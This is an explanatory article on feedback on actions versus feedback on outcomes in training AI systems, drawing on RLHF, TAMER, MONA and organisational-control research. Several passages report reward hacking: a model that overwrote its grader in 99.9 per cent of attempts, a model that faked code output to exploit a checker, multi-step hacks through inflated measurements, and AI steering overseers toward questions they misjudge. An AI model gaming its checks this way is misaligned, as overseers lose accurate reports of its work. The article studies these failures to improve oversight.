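# Feedback on actions versus feedback on outcomes when overseers cannot judge correctness

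## What are feedback on actions and feedback on outcomes?

Feedback on actions and feedback on outcomes are two ways of training an AI system by judging its work. Someone who gives feedback on actions scores one thing the system did, such as a line of a proof or a piece of advice, without waiting to see how everything turns out. Someone who gives feedback on outcomes scores what came of the work, such as the final answer, the finished program, or the patient's health a year later. Developers use both, and both assume that the person judging knows enough to score the work accurately. That assumption will fail more often as AI systems take on work that their makers could not do or check themselves.

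### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. Suppose an AI adviser reads the records of people with back pain and recommends treatments, whose effects show a year later. The adviser is the *agent*, the AI system in training. The *overseer* is the person, group or model whose judgements developers use to train or check the agent, such as a senior doctor. The *state* is the situation the agent faces, here the patient's record. An *action* is whatever the agent does in that state, such as recommending exercise or tablets. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The rule can involve chance, so the adviser might recommend exercise to half the patients with a given record and tablets to the other half. A *reward* is a number that scores what happened, here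 1 if the patient is well after a year and 0 if not.

The *value* of a state is the total future reward expected if the agent keeps following its policy. Suppose recovery earns a reward of 1, and 80 per cent of patients with mild back pain recover with exercise and 60 per cent with tablets. If an adviser recommends each treatment half the time, the value for a mild case is 0.7. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than what the agent would do on average, so exercise has an advantage of +0.1 and tablets −0.1. Among severe cases, 30 per cent recover with exercise and 20 per cent with tablets, so the value is 0.25 and exercise has an advantage of +0.05. Tablets for a mild case succeed twice as often as exercise for a severe one, even though exercise is the better choice in both cases. An adviser rewarded on raw results would therefore score higher just for having easier patients.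 Advantage removes this effect by comparing each action with the adviser's average for the same kind of patient.

In symbols, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ as

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right],$$

which is the average, over everything that might happen, of the summed rewards $R$ at each of $H$ steps. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a factor below 1 makes later rewards count for less. If the first action is fixed too, the same average becomes the value of that action, $Q_\pi(s,a)$, and the advantage is $Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$.

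Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that the agent more often takes actions that lead to high total reward. Nobody has to tell the agent which action was right, so the learning algorithm has to work out which earlier actions caused a later result. Researchers call this problem *credit assignment*. If the adviser orders a scan, changes a dose twice and sends the patient to a physiotherapist, and the patient recovers, any of these four actions may have caused the recovery, or none. The algorithm has to find out which actions help by comparing many patients.

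Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but for many tasks nobody can write down a formula for doing well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback gets the reward from people's judgements instead. A person could in principle score every action as it happens, but Kaufmann and colleagues say this is usually impractical because it takes too much labour, the agent has to wait for each score, and people struggle to give consistent numbers. So developers commonly ask for judgements less often, and make them easier by showing a person two pieces of behaviour and asking which is better.

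A *reward model* turns those scattered answers into a score for anything the agent does. Developers train it to predict judgements and then use it in the overseer's place. With comparisons, they usually assume that a person prefers behaviour 1 to behaviour 2 with probability $1/(1+e^{R_2-R_1})$, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two scores. If one behaviour scores one point higher, the person prefers it about 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to fit the answers people gave as closely as possible. A reward model can also learn the overseer's mistakes, and an agent that searches hard for high scores may find them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this by its standard name, *reward hacking*, which means that the agent scores highly in a way its designers would reject if they understood it.

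### Three distinctions that people run together

*Action feedback* is a judgement of one action or step, given without waiting for the final result. *Outcome feedback* is a judgement of the final result, whether that is an answer, a finished product or a consequence in the world. Training on action feedback is called *process supervision*, and training on outcome feedback alone is called *outcome supervision*. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) defines the two kinds of supervision by the data they record. Both record every state and action, but process supervision also records a reward for each step, while outcome supervision records only the sum of those rewards at the end. A process reward model learns to predict scores for steps, and an outcome reward model learns to predict scores for whole pieces of work.

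The sum is a mathematical convenience. A real overseer can approve of every step and still dislike the outcome, or the reverse. The distinction between feedback on actions and feedback on outcomes also combines three separate choices.

One choice is how much of the agent's behaviour the overseer judges at once. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a range from a single action, through a stretch of behaviour and a whole episode, to the agent's conduct in general. The owner of a household robot might comment on where it put one object or on how it cleaned the room. What counts as a step depends on where someone draws the line, and this has caused confusion. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, objected at first that the term was "almost a shell game", because each step that an AI system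 prints out is itself the outcome of thinking that nobody saw. On the reading he later settled on, the system could brainstorm in private for five hours and then propose sending an email, and the proposal would be the step that the overseer judges. The overseer scores the hidden thinking only through that proposal. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make the step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately, which seems sensible but presumes that such a unit exists.

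Feedback also differs in whether the overseer judges before the consequences are visible (*foresight feedback*) or after (*hindsight feedback*). *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the foresight value of advice as the benefit a person expects from it, given their beliefs at the end of the conversation. This measure has a weakness because the adviser helped form those beliefs. If the adviser describes a back treatment too favorably, the patient expects more benefit, but the treatment works no better. Hindsight feedback replaces the person's expectation with what happened or, in the method *RLHS* proposes, with a simulation of what would probably happen.

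Writers on both sides of the debate tend to treat these two choices as one. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) contrasts human "prejudgement", an expert's decision about whether an action is good, with "grounded" rewards that measure what the action did. Ought, a research organisation that favours supervising process, describes a business adviser that learns either from decisions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand or from decisions that look good in hindsight on measures such as business returns. In both contrasts, the overseer judges either steps early or results late. But the two choices can be made separately, as the medical adviser shows. Suppose it now works in two steps, first choosing a test and then recommending a treatment.

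| | Before the effects show | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| **The doctor judges a step** | Scores the choice of test on the day | Goes back to the choice of test and scores it, knowing how the patient fared |
| **The doctor judges a result** | Scores the complete treatment plan before the patient starts it | Scores the patient's health |

Only the top left cell is action feedback in the strict sense. In the top right cell, the doctor names a step, but the result informs the score. The distinction does not depend on whether a person or an instrument supplies the number. Silver and Sutton count a patient's report of pain as a grounded reward because the patient is reporting an effect rather than guessing at one.

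The remaining choice is made in the training algorithm, not by the overseer. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits earlier actions for later rewards, while *myopic training* reinforces each action only according to its immediate reward. At state $s_i$, ordinary training favours the action with the highest $r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}[v(s_{i+1})]$, the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, whereas myopic training favours the action with the highest $r(s_i,a)$.

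As an invented example, suppose the doctor gives the adviser 0.2 for ordering a blood test, because the test is a nuisance, and 0.3 for skipping it. The adviser's later recommendation gets 0.9 with the test result and 0.5 without it. Ordinary training compares the totals, 1.1 and 0.8, so the adviser learns to order the test. Myopic training on the same scores compares only the first ones, 0.2 and 0.3, so the adviser learns to skip it. The doctor can fix this by adding a forecast to the first score. If the doctor expects the test to improve the later advice by 0.4, ordering it gets 0.6, which is more than the 0.3 for skipping it. In MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", Farquhar and colleagues combine myopic training with this kind of forecast by adding the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects to the immediate reward. The agent can still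 act with the distant future in view, but it has to rely on the overseer's foresight.

Myopic training is meant to prevent what Farquhar and colleagues call *multi-step reward hacking*, a scheme that takes at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Suppose the final score measures improvement since the first test, and one available test makes patients look sicker than they are. An adviser that orders this test will seem to achieve remarkable recoveries. Ordinary training uses the inflated score to reinforce the choice of test, even if the doctor never notices anything wrong. Myopic training gives that choice no credit for what came later. It does not protect against a single recommendation that looks better than it is.

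The three choices can be combined in any way, but the combinations don't always have the same effect. If the doctor waits a year and then grades the choice of test by how well the patient seems to have done, the inflated recovery affects the grade through the doctor's judgment, even though the algorithm passed nothing back. For that reason, Farquhar and colleagues require that approval not depend on the observed consequences of the action.

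### Valid steps and useful steps

An overseer who judges a single step before seeing its outcome may be asking whether the step is *valid*, meaning correct in itself, or *useful*, meaning that it makes a good result more likely.

A student proving that the sum of two odd numbers is even might start by writing the numbers as $2m+1$ and $2n+1$. This step is valid, and it is useful because adding the two expressions gives $2(m+n+1)$. The student might then write that the square of an odd number is odd. A strict marker would accept this step because it is also valid, but it brings the student no closer to finishing the proof. In the terms above, its advantage is about zero, or slightly negative if the student is short of time.

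An invalid step can also lead to a correct answer. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is right, but the method is invalid. Outcome feedback on this one problem would reinforce the method, while checking whether the step is valid would catch the error.

Usefulness also depends on who continues from the step, because advantage is relative to a policy. A hint that a strong mathematician could turn into a proof may be useless to a weak one. A step's validity does not depend on who continues. A doctor needs to know medicine to judge whether a recommendation is consistent with the evidence, but also needs to know what the adviser and the patient will do next to judge whether it will help the patient. A score is hard to interpret without a record of whether the overseer was judging validity or usefulness.

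### What "cannot judge correctness" can mean

Sometimes the overseer cannot tell whether a step is sound. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo, playing the champion Lee Sedol, made a move in the second game that top players thought was a blunder and only later understood was brilliant. Anyone scoring the moves one at a time would have marked it down, but the rules of Go still determine who won. Silver and Sutton argue more generally that an agent that learns only from prejudgement cannot discover strategies its raters fail to appreciate.

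Sometimes the overseer cannot assess the result. Ought gives the example of a person who asks for a review of the research on whether iron supplements would benefit them. They cannot check the answer independently, but they can check whether each study was a randomised trial, whether its subjects were similar to them, and whether the reviewer excluded badly biased studies. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them, without having seen a series of similar telescopes succeed.

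An overseer may also be able to recognise a good result but see it too late to use in training. The adviser's result, which takes a year, is a mild case. Ought's examples include forecasts over decades, such as the long-term consequences of vaccines, as well as policy and institutional planning. Developers cannot wait that long to train a model, so they must either ask for a forecast or reward something they can measure sooner. For the adviser, this might be pain after two weeks, which strong tablets could reduce while the back gets no better.

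That last possibility is an example of another difficulty, in which the overseer sees only how the work or its result appears. Ought describes this as the gap between "things seem good" and "things are good". A step can seem good because a confident explanation hides a poor recommendation, and a result can seem good because the pain score falls while the injury remains. Unlike the other three difficulties, this one may leave the overseer unaware that anything is wrong. A doctor who cannot follow an argument can say so and abstain, but a doctor persuaded by a wrong answer gives it a high score in good faith.

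It also changes the kind of error in the feedback. *Random error* goes in both directions and averages out over many judgements, so the adviser can still learn from a doctor who is merely hurried or uncertain, given enough patients. *Systematic error* goes in the same direction each time, so more judgements do not remove it. If confident explanations reliably get an extra tenth of a point, a thousand more ratings will only give the adviser a more precise estimate of how much confidence raises its score.

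## What must the overseer know to give each kind of feedback?

What an overseer needs to know depends on what the score measures. To judge whether a step is valid, the overseer needs to know the rules of the field and the facts of the case, but not what will happen later. Ought gives the example of archaeologists dating the first stone tools. Nobody will ever observe the tools' true age, but an archaeologist can still check the reasoning. Archaeologists date the tools by the layer of sediment around them, and they use iron-bearing minerals in that layer to infer the state of the earth's magnetic field when the layer formed.

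The rules also have to fit the question. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, certifies that a proof establishes a statement as written, which may not be the statement its writer intended. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers. One audit it describes found 4,833 flaws in five collections of mathematical tasks for Lean, including statements that were vacuously true and others that could not be proved.

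Judging whether a step is useful takes more. Writing out the value of action $a$ in state $s$ one step ahead shows why:

$$Q_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a)+\gamma V_\pi(s')\bigr],$$

where $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the chance that the action leads to state $s'$. The overseer needs a model of what the action leads to (the $P$) and a sense of how good that would be (the $V$), and can get either one wrong. Suppose a scan finds a treatable cause in 10 per cent of back patients and raises those patients' chance of recovery from 60 to 90 per cent. Ordering the scan then adds 3 percentage points to the average patient's chance. A doctor who thinks that scans find a cause in 40 per cent of patients will credit the order with 12 points.

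Checking validity also misses harms that the agent never considered. *Process Oversight*, a guide to supervising AI reasoning, compares this with how people drive species to extinction, mostly by clearing forests and building on land without considering the animals. The builders' plans would include no step in which anyone decided to kill off a species, so an overseer reading them would have to predict the extinction themselves in order to object.

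Outcome feedback requires less knowledge of the work itself. *Process Oversight* gives the example of an AI system that designs computer chips. Its developers can score a finished design on power consumption and area, but they would need an expert in chip layout to score each layout decision. Outcome feedback also has four requirements of its own.

| What the overseer judges | What the overseer needs | What happens without it |
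|---|---|---|
| Whether a step is valid | The rules of the field and the facts of the case | Steps that break an unfamiliar rule get through |
| Whether a step is useful | A model of what the step leads to, and of how good that is | Plausible steps score well and good but strange ones score badly |
| Whether an outcome is good | A result that arrives in time for training | Developers reward an early stand-in, such as pain after two weeks |
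| | The ability to recognise a good result | Good results score as failures, or bad ones as successes |
| | Enough attempts to tell skill from luck | Training reinforces whatever happened to precede success |
| | A measurement that the agent cannot influence | The agent improves the measurement instead of the result |

Recognising a good result can be hard even where it looks trivial. "1/2" and "0.5" are the same answer, but a checker that compares strings of characters may reject one of them. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which four set-ups of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. A model may also be able to influence the measurement. They describe an experiment in which a small language model could overwrite the program that graded its code. It ended up tampering in 99.9 per cent of attempts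 and solving 1.2 per cent of the problems.

### The two treatments

Suppose treatment A helps 70 per cent of patients with a certain record and treatment B helps 60 per cent, so the adviser should learn to recommend A.

One doctor rates each recommendation before the patient starts treatment. She is convinced that B is better, so she always scores it above A. The adviser learns to recommend B, however many ratings she supplies.

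A second doctor leans the right way but wavers. Asked to compare the two treatments, he prefers A 60 per cent of the time, and each answer is independent of the others. One rating picks the better treatment with probability 0.6. A majority of 11 ratings picks it about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 does so with probability

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{101-k}\approx 0.98.$$

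The hospital could also ignore both doctors, assign treatments at random and count recoveries. For a conventional two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the number of patients needed for each treatment is about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.7\times0.3+0.6\times0.4]}{(0.7-0.6)^2}\approx 353.$$

The trial therefore needs roughly 700 patients and a year to establish what the wavering doctor could supply in 101 quick answers. His answers are enough only because he already knows something about back pain. The convinced doctor's adviser would have good reason to run the trial, even at that size. When a long chain of actions precedes each result, the adviser also needs enough attempts to work out how much each action contributed, a problem theorists have studied separately.

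Counting recoveries can also mislead if the records are wrong. Suppose the clinic records 30 per cent of B's failures as successes, perhaps because B's patients tend to feel better on the day of their check-up. B then appears to help 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 72 per cent of patients, while A, whose records are accurate, still appears to help 70 per cent. A larger trial makes the wrong result more likely. B would come out ahead about seven times in ten with 353 patients per treatment, and more than 99 times in a hundred with 8,000.

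Suppose the clinic misrecords 30 per cent of failures as successes under *both* treatments. A appears to help 79 per cent of patients and B 72. Every error still makes a treatment look better than it is, but A still ranks first, and the hospital needs about 590 patients per treatment instead of 353. Errors in one direction therefore mainly slow the comparison if they affect the options equally, and do the real damage when they favour one option.

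### Which errors average out

The wavering doctor's success depends heavily on his answers being independent. Nine independent judges who each correctly prefer A 60 per cent of the time would pick it by majority about 73 per cent of the time. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of nine leading AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. Exactly two independent votes, with a coin toss to break ties, would be right 60 per cent of the time, the same as one judge.

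Human raters also make some of the same errors as one another. Metz and colleagues list known biases: people give more positive ratings than negative ones, favour long or expert-sounding outputs, and let earlier examples influence later scores. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that similar biases can cause systematic errors when people evaluate AI systems more capable than themselves. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions can share a bias, which the reward model then learns as if it were a preference.

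For errors that depend only on whether an answer is right, Gupta and Joshi use a simple measure of how much signal survives. If a checker accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, the learning signal shrinks by the factor

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

In the clinic that misrecords failures under both treatments, $J$ is 0.7, which is why a gap of 10 points became 7. At $J=0$ the feedback contains no information, and below zero it trains the agent in the wrong direction, as the convinced doctor does. Above zero, agents can learn even when much of the feedback is wrong. In one experiment in the review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of questions, which makes $J$ only 0.2. A Qwen model still improved from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85 per cent with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed with only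 30 per cent reversed, so $J$ alone can't predict whether training will succeed, even when errors are random.

It is much less informative about errors that an agent can learn to trigger. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an accurate checker, both went from about 20 per cent correct to about 90. The researchers then introduced various errors into the checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but left final accuracy about the same. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3 per cent, compared with 85.6 with the accurate checker, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent.

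The two words did different damage because they came with different kinds of answers. An answer that opens with "Certainly" usually goes on to do the sum properly. The model worked "python" into its answers by writing imitation code and making up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the average true advantage of the answers that contain the trigger. If the trigger is common and its answers are worse than average, rewarding it makes the model unlearn arithmetic. If its answers are better than average, the model stops improving, because it gets full reward whether or not the sum is right.

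The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted the results of training. A checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the true answer caused a plateau. When the researchers changed it to accept near misses on only one side, it made fewer errors at first, but the results got worse. Rejecting correct answers did much less harm than accepting wrong ones. When a checker rejected every correct answer in English, one model switched to Chinese and kept learning, though with some delay.

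These errors were planted in one arithmetic task, and ordinary ones may be harder to find. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, faulty software tests inflated scores during training but did not change accuracy on new problems, and the share of wrong programs that passed the tests did not grow over 800 training steps. The research is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model used a Qwen model. Still, the evidence seems fairly clear that an overseer's average accuracy matters less than whether the agent can find the places where the overseer rewards bad work.

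Training makes those places matter more. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a doctor spots 95 per cent of the adviser's bad recommendations on the first day. Her feedback trains away the kinds she can spot, so most of the bad recommendations that remain are kinds she can't. She then catches a smaller share of them, even though she is as good a doctor as before.

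*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), proposes addressing systematic error by asking different questions. If a doctor is convinced that one treatment is better, the hospital might ask her how many of her patients on each treatment were back at work after a year, instead of asking again which is better. A low error rate doesn't make an overseer reliable, because the rate depends on which questions come up. UK AISI points out that trained AI systems may steer people towards strange questions on which human error is concentrated.

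### How organisations decide what to judge

Managers had to choose between judging work and judging results long before AI developers did. Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, starts from a company that distributed spare parts. Its purchasing department bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers with 22 employees. Its warehouses needed about 1,400, of whom about 150 were managers. A buyer could ask three or four manufacturers for a price and had no need to study how any of them made the part. A warehouse foreman had to watch people work. (Shifting boxes also takes more hands than placing orders, so the headcounts overstate the point.)

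Ouchi sorts forms of control by two kinds of knowledge, with an example of each combination.

| | Managers can measure the output | Managers cannot measure the output well |
|---|---|---|
| **They understand how the work produces results** | Judge behaviour or output (the Apollo moon programme) | Judge behaviour (a tin-can factory) |
| **They do not** | Judge output (a fashion boutique) | Rely on selection and shared values (a research laboratory) |

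Anyone who sees every machine and worker in a can factory following the right procedure knows that proper cans are coming out, without inspecting them. Nobody can write such a procedure for choosing dresses that will sell, but a dress shop can count each buyer's sales, margins and markdowns. Apollo's managers could have judged either the steps or the outcome. They had hundreds of controllers monitor each step because even one failure would have been unacceptable. Outcome feedback doesn't suit such tasks because it requires failures to learn from.

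The research laboratory is the hard case because its managers have no rules that lead to discoveries, and the value of a discovery may not be clear for ten, twenty or fifty years. Ouchi's answer is *clan* control, in which the laboratory hires people whose long training has taught them to care about the right things, and keeps customs, such as seminars and publication, that reward those attitudes. Ouchi thinks measuring anyway is worse, because a control system built on unreliable measurements will probably "systematically reward a narrow range of maladaptive behavior". People who work together must be able either to trust each other or to monitor each other closely.

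Ouchi's boutique pays for results because nobody can specify the right actions. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, builds an economic model of this idea. The three studies of sharecroppers that Prendergast cites found more performance pay where results were more uncertain, as did three of five studies of franchising. The other two franchising studies found no relationship, and studies of executives were split. Standard theory had predicted less performance pay where results are uncertain, since employees dislike risking their wages.

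His explanation starts with a construction firm that has projects in Canada and Armenia. Headquarters knows how to do business in Canada, so it makes most of the decisions there, watches what the manager does and pays him a salary. It has little idea what will work in Armenia, so it lets the manager there decide and ties his pay to the project's profit, because that is the only check it has.

In the simplest version of the model, the manager chooses between two projects whose payoffs vary around the same average with standard deviation $\sigma$. The manager knows both payoffs and headquarters knows neither. If headquarters watches only effort, it gets the average payoff. A manager paid on results picks the better project, which is worth $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ more on average, or about $0.56\sigma$. Paying for results is the better choice if

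$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}>m_y-m_e+\frac{B}{2},$$

where $m_y$ is the cost of measuring output, $m_e$ is the cost of watching effort, and $B$ is the small private benefit that the manager gets from a favourite project. If measuring output costs \$300,000 more than watching effort and $B$ is negligible, paying for results wins once $\sigma$ exceeds about \$530,000. The more headquarters stands to lose by guessing, the more it should pay for results. In between, Prendergast shows that it can do best by ruling out the least promising project, leaving the manager to choose among the others, and still watching effort. An overseer who can't pick the best action may well be able to veto the worst.

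Prendergast acknowledges that the argument depends on an honest measure of output. If the accounts are also easier to doctor in Armenia, the conclusion can reverse. A surgeon whose pay depends on death rates may turn away risky patients, and colleagues would notice this with routine appendix operations but perhaps not with experimental surgery. An overseer who doesn't know which action is right often doesn't know the result either. *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*, a later laboratory experiment by Corgnet and Hernán-González, gives more support to the standard theory. It found that principals lowered performance pay when the link between effort and output was noisier. Such noise is different from uncertainty about which action is right, so both results can hold.

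### Where the comparison with AI holds and breaks

This logic also applies well when the agent knows more than its overseer. Experts who would have marked down AlphaGo's surprising move were like a headquarters that doesn't know what its manager in Armenia should do, and the result of the game was a better measure of the move. An agent can exploit a flawed checker, just as a surgeon judged on death rates can lower them by turning away the sickest patients.

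But Prendergast's manager already knows which project pays, and the contract only gives him a reason to act on it. An AI adviser may not know that A beats B and has to learn it from feedback, which is why outcome feedback requires hundreds of patients while headquarters needs only one contract. A model trained on the medical literature is somewhere in between. Prendergast's headquarters also has a complete list of the possible actions and can forbid any of them. An AI overseer may never have thought of the action that does the harm, and training searches for such actions by making far more attempts than any employee could. Egashira and colleagues' models produced 256 answers at each step for up to 500 steps, or up to 128,000 attempts to find what the checker would reward.

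Ouchi's clan control is the hardest to transfer to AI systems. A laboratory can hire scientists because their years of schooling and the judgement of people who know them give some evidence of what they value. Developers have to instil an AI system's values through training, much of which uses the same ratings and measurements that a research laboratory cannot rely on. They would need other evidence that the system had learned the intended values before they could trust it with work that nobody can judge.

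## What does a person's rating of an agent's action tell the agent?

In the simplest form of action feedback, a trainer watches an agent work and presses one key when it does something good and another when it does something bad. Researchers have trained game-playing programs and small robots this way. Before the agent can learn from a key press, its designer has to decide what the press means. It could mean that the action was good in itself, that it was the best action available, or that it was better than what the agent usually does. These readings can conflict, and a designer who picks the wrong one can produce an agent that avoids the goal the trainer wants it to reach.

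### TAMER

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, treat each press as a direct label on a recent action. Their method is TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". A TAMER agent learns to predict the trainer's ratings and does whatever it predicts the trainer will rate highest. It repeats four steps:

1. The agent observes the state $s$ and predicts the rating $\hat H(s,a)$ that the trainer would give each available action $a$.
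2. It takes the action with the highest predicted rating.
3. If the trainer responds with a rating $h$, the agent computes the error, $h-\hat H(s,a)$, and adjusts its model to make the error smaller.
4. If the trainer does nothing, the agent leaves the model alone, because the trainer may have looked away, or may be satisfied and have stopped.

Suppose the agent predicts a rating of 0.2 for laying a Tetris piece flat, and the trainer presses "good", which counts as 1. The error is 0.8, so the agent raises its prediction for that placement and for similar ones. After a few "bad" presses, an action's predicted rating falls below that of some alternative, which the agent then tries. Knox and Stone found that this led the agent to try enough different actions without choosing any at random.

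In fast tasks, the agent has moved on by the time the trainer reacts. TAMER therefore divides each rating among recent steps, according to how likely it is that the trainer was responding to each one. A step that began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it gets the share

$$c_i=\int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx,$$

where $f$ is the probability density of the trainer's delay. In one experiment, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. A step that fell wholly inside that window got 0.15/0.4 of the credit, or 37.5 per cent.

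This division goes wrong if the trainer is responding to something that hasn't happened yet. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) gives the example of an owner who shouts "No!" at a dog staring at a cupcake. The owner doesn't mind the staring but wants to stop the dog from eating the cupcake. In an earlier experiment cited in the paper, 15 of 18 people rewarded an agent for objects it was facing but had never touched, and interviews suggested that many were encouraging what they thought it was about to do.

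Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. After two practice runs each, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines in the third game. Programs that learned from the game's score were far slower. Of the four that Knox and Stone list, three had learned nothing by game 100, and the fourth took 120 games to reach 50 lines. But after 3,000 games, one of those three cleared 586,103 lines per game.

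Nineteen people trained agents on "mountain car", in which a car between two hills must rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to reach the top of one. Throughout the 20 attempts, their agents on average beat a conventional reinforcement learner tuned for quick results. They also beat one tuned for the longer run for the first five attempts, then did about equally well. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

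Ratings therefore helped the agents improve quickly at first but did not bring them to a high level of play. Most of the Tetris trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the agent any better. The limit was partly due to the algorithm, since Knox and Stone report in *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* that a later version "anecdotally" played five to ten times as well. Even that would be only about a thousandth of the best score from learning on results.

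### What the trainer has to know

TAMER learns quickly because the trainer does the credit assignment. A program that learns Tetris from the score has to discover that a gap it left twenty pieces ago caused the loss, whereas a trainer can see the gap appear and press "bad" at once. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a checkers trainer may punish a move that will lead to trouble later, even though it loses no pieces now. They assume that the trainer already considers long-term effects when rating an action, so the agent only has to maximise the next rating.

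The trainer judges whether a step is useful. When the researchers had the agent predict ratings from the state alone, it learned nothing appreciable, but predicting them from the state and action together worked. They explain that a trainer can then teach a policy by making the best action in each state score highest, without having to rank all the states against one another.

Knox and Stone acknowledge that always taking the highest-rated action is not enough if the trainer is unaware of some actions or doesn't know their value. They say the agent then needs another way of choosing what to try. I think this solves only part of the problem, because the trainer would still have to rate the unfamiliar action after the agent tried it. If an expert marked down a move like AlphaGo's, nothing in TAMER would correct the mistake, because the agent never learns who won. Knox and Stone leave tasks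 with delayed results or hidden behaviour to future work.

### Why ratings should not be summed like rewards

A designer might instead treat the ratings as rewards and use ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise their sum. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in ten steps, and the trainer rates each one +1. The episode then ends with a total reward of 10. The robot can also walk around a four-step loop that the trainer rates +1, +1, +1 and −1, because three of the steps look like progress and one undoes it. Each lap adds 2, so 100 steps around the loop earn 50. The robot therefore gets more reward by circling than by reaching the goal, even though the trainer criticises the right step on every lap.

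Discounting later rewards helps only if the discount is fairly steep. With a discount factor of 0.9, the route to the goal is worth about 6.5 and endless circling about 5.8. With a factor of 0.99, the route is worth about 9.6 and circling about 50.8. Circling becomes the more valuable option at a factor of around 0.92, and designers of ordinary reinforcement learning rarely set the factor below 0.9. A TAMER agent in effect uses a discount factor of 0. When it reaches the fourth step of the loop, it looks for an action with a predicted rating higher than −1 and leaves the loop if it finds one.

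Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the "positive circuits" problem and attribute it to human trainers' generosity. Of 46 people who had trained agents in Tetris or mountain car, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more positive reward than negative.

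To test the effect of discounting, Knox and Stone used models of 19 trainers' ratings from the mountain car experiment as reward functions. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 produced the worst possible performance, and with 0.99, 18 did. The agents collected more predicted approval than before while failing at the task, and the five that the researchers watched all went round in circles. However, these trainers had originally taught agents that maximized only the next rating, and they might have rated differently if they had seen the circling.

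A second experiment therefore let people respond to the agent they were training. Forty-two people, recruited through an online labour market, each taught a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 cells. Each robot used one of five discount factors. Robots with a factor of 0 reached the water all five times significantly more often than robots with a factor of 1. Trainers adapted, and most of those whose robots had a factor of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment than reward. One trainer, whose robot had a factor of 0.9, complained that only the punishment key seemed to work. Even so, 35 of the 42 trainers gave ratings that added up to a positive total around at least one loop, including half of those who gave more punishment than reward overall.

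One remedy is to continue the task after the robot reaches the goal. In a third experiment, reaching the water sent the robot back to the start, and its future ratings there counted as consequences of having arrived. Success was then about the same for every discount factor below 1. A trainer's general generosity does no harm in a task that never ends, because adding a constant to every rating leaves the best policy unchanged. If the task ends at the goal, however, the same generosity gives the robot a reason to avoid the goal, since arriving means losing future positive ratings.

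Looking further ahead also helped robots adapt when the researchers blocked the best route near the goal. Of the 19 successfully trained robots with a discount factor of 0.99, 9 found another way within 100 steps, while no robot with a factor below 0.9 did. Unlike the short-sighted robots, which had learned only which way to turn in each cell, the far-sighted ones had learned something about where the trainer wanted them to go.

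This success depended on the robot recalculating the value of all 30 cells many times between steps. When it planned mostly from nearby cells, as an agent in a large task must, its median time to first reach the water rose from 70 steps to 250. Knox and Stone think generous ratings made the cells the robot had already considered look better than the ones it hadn't. They recommend maximising immediate ratings in current applications. Farquhar and colleagues also shorten the agent's horizon in MONA, but as a safety measure.

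### Better than what?

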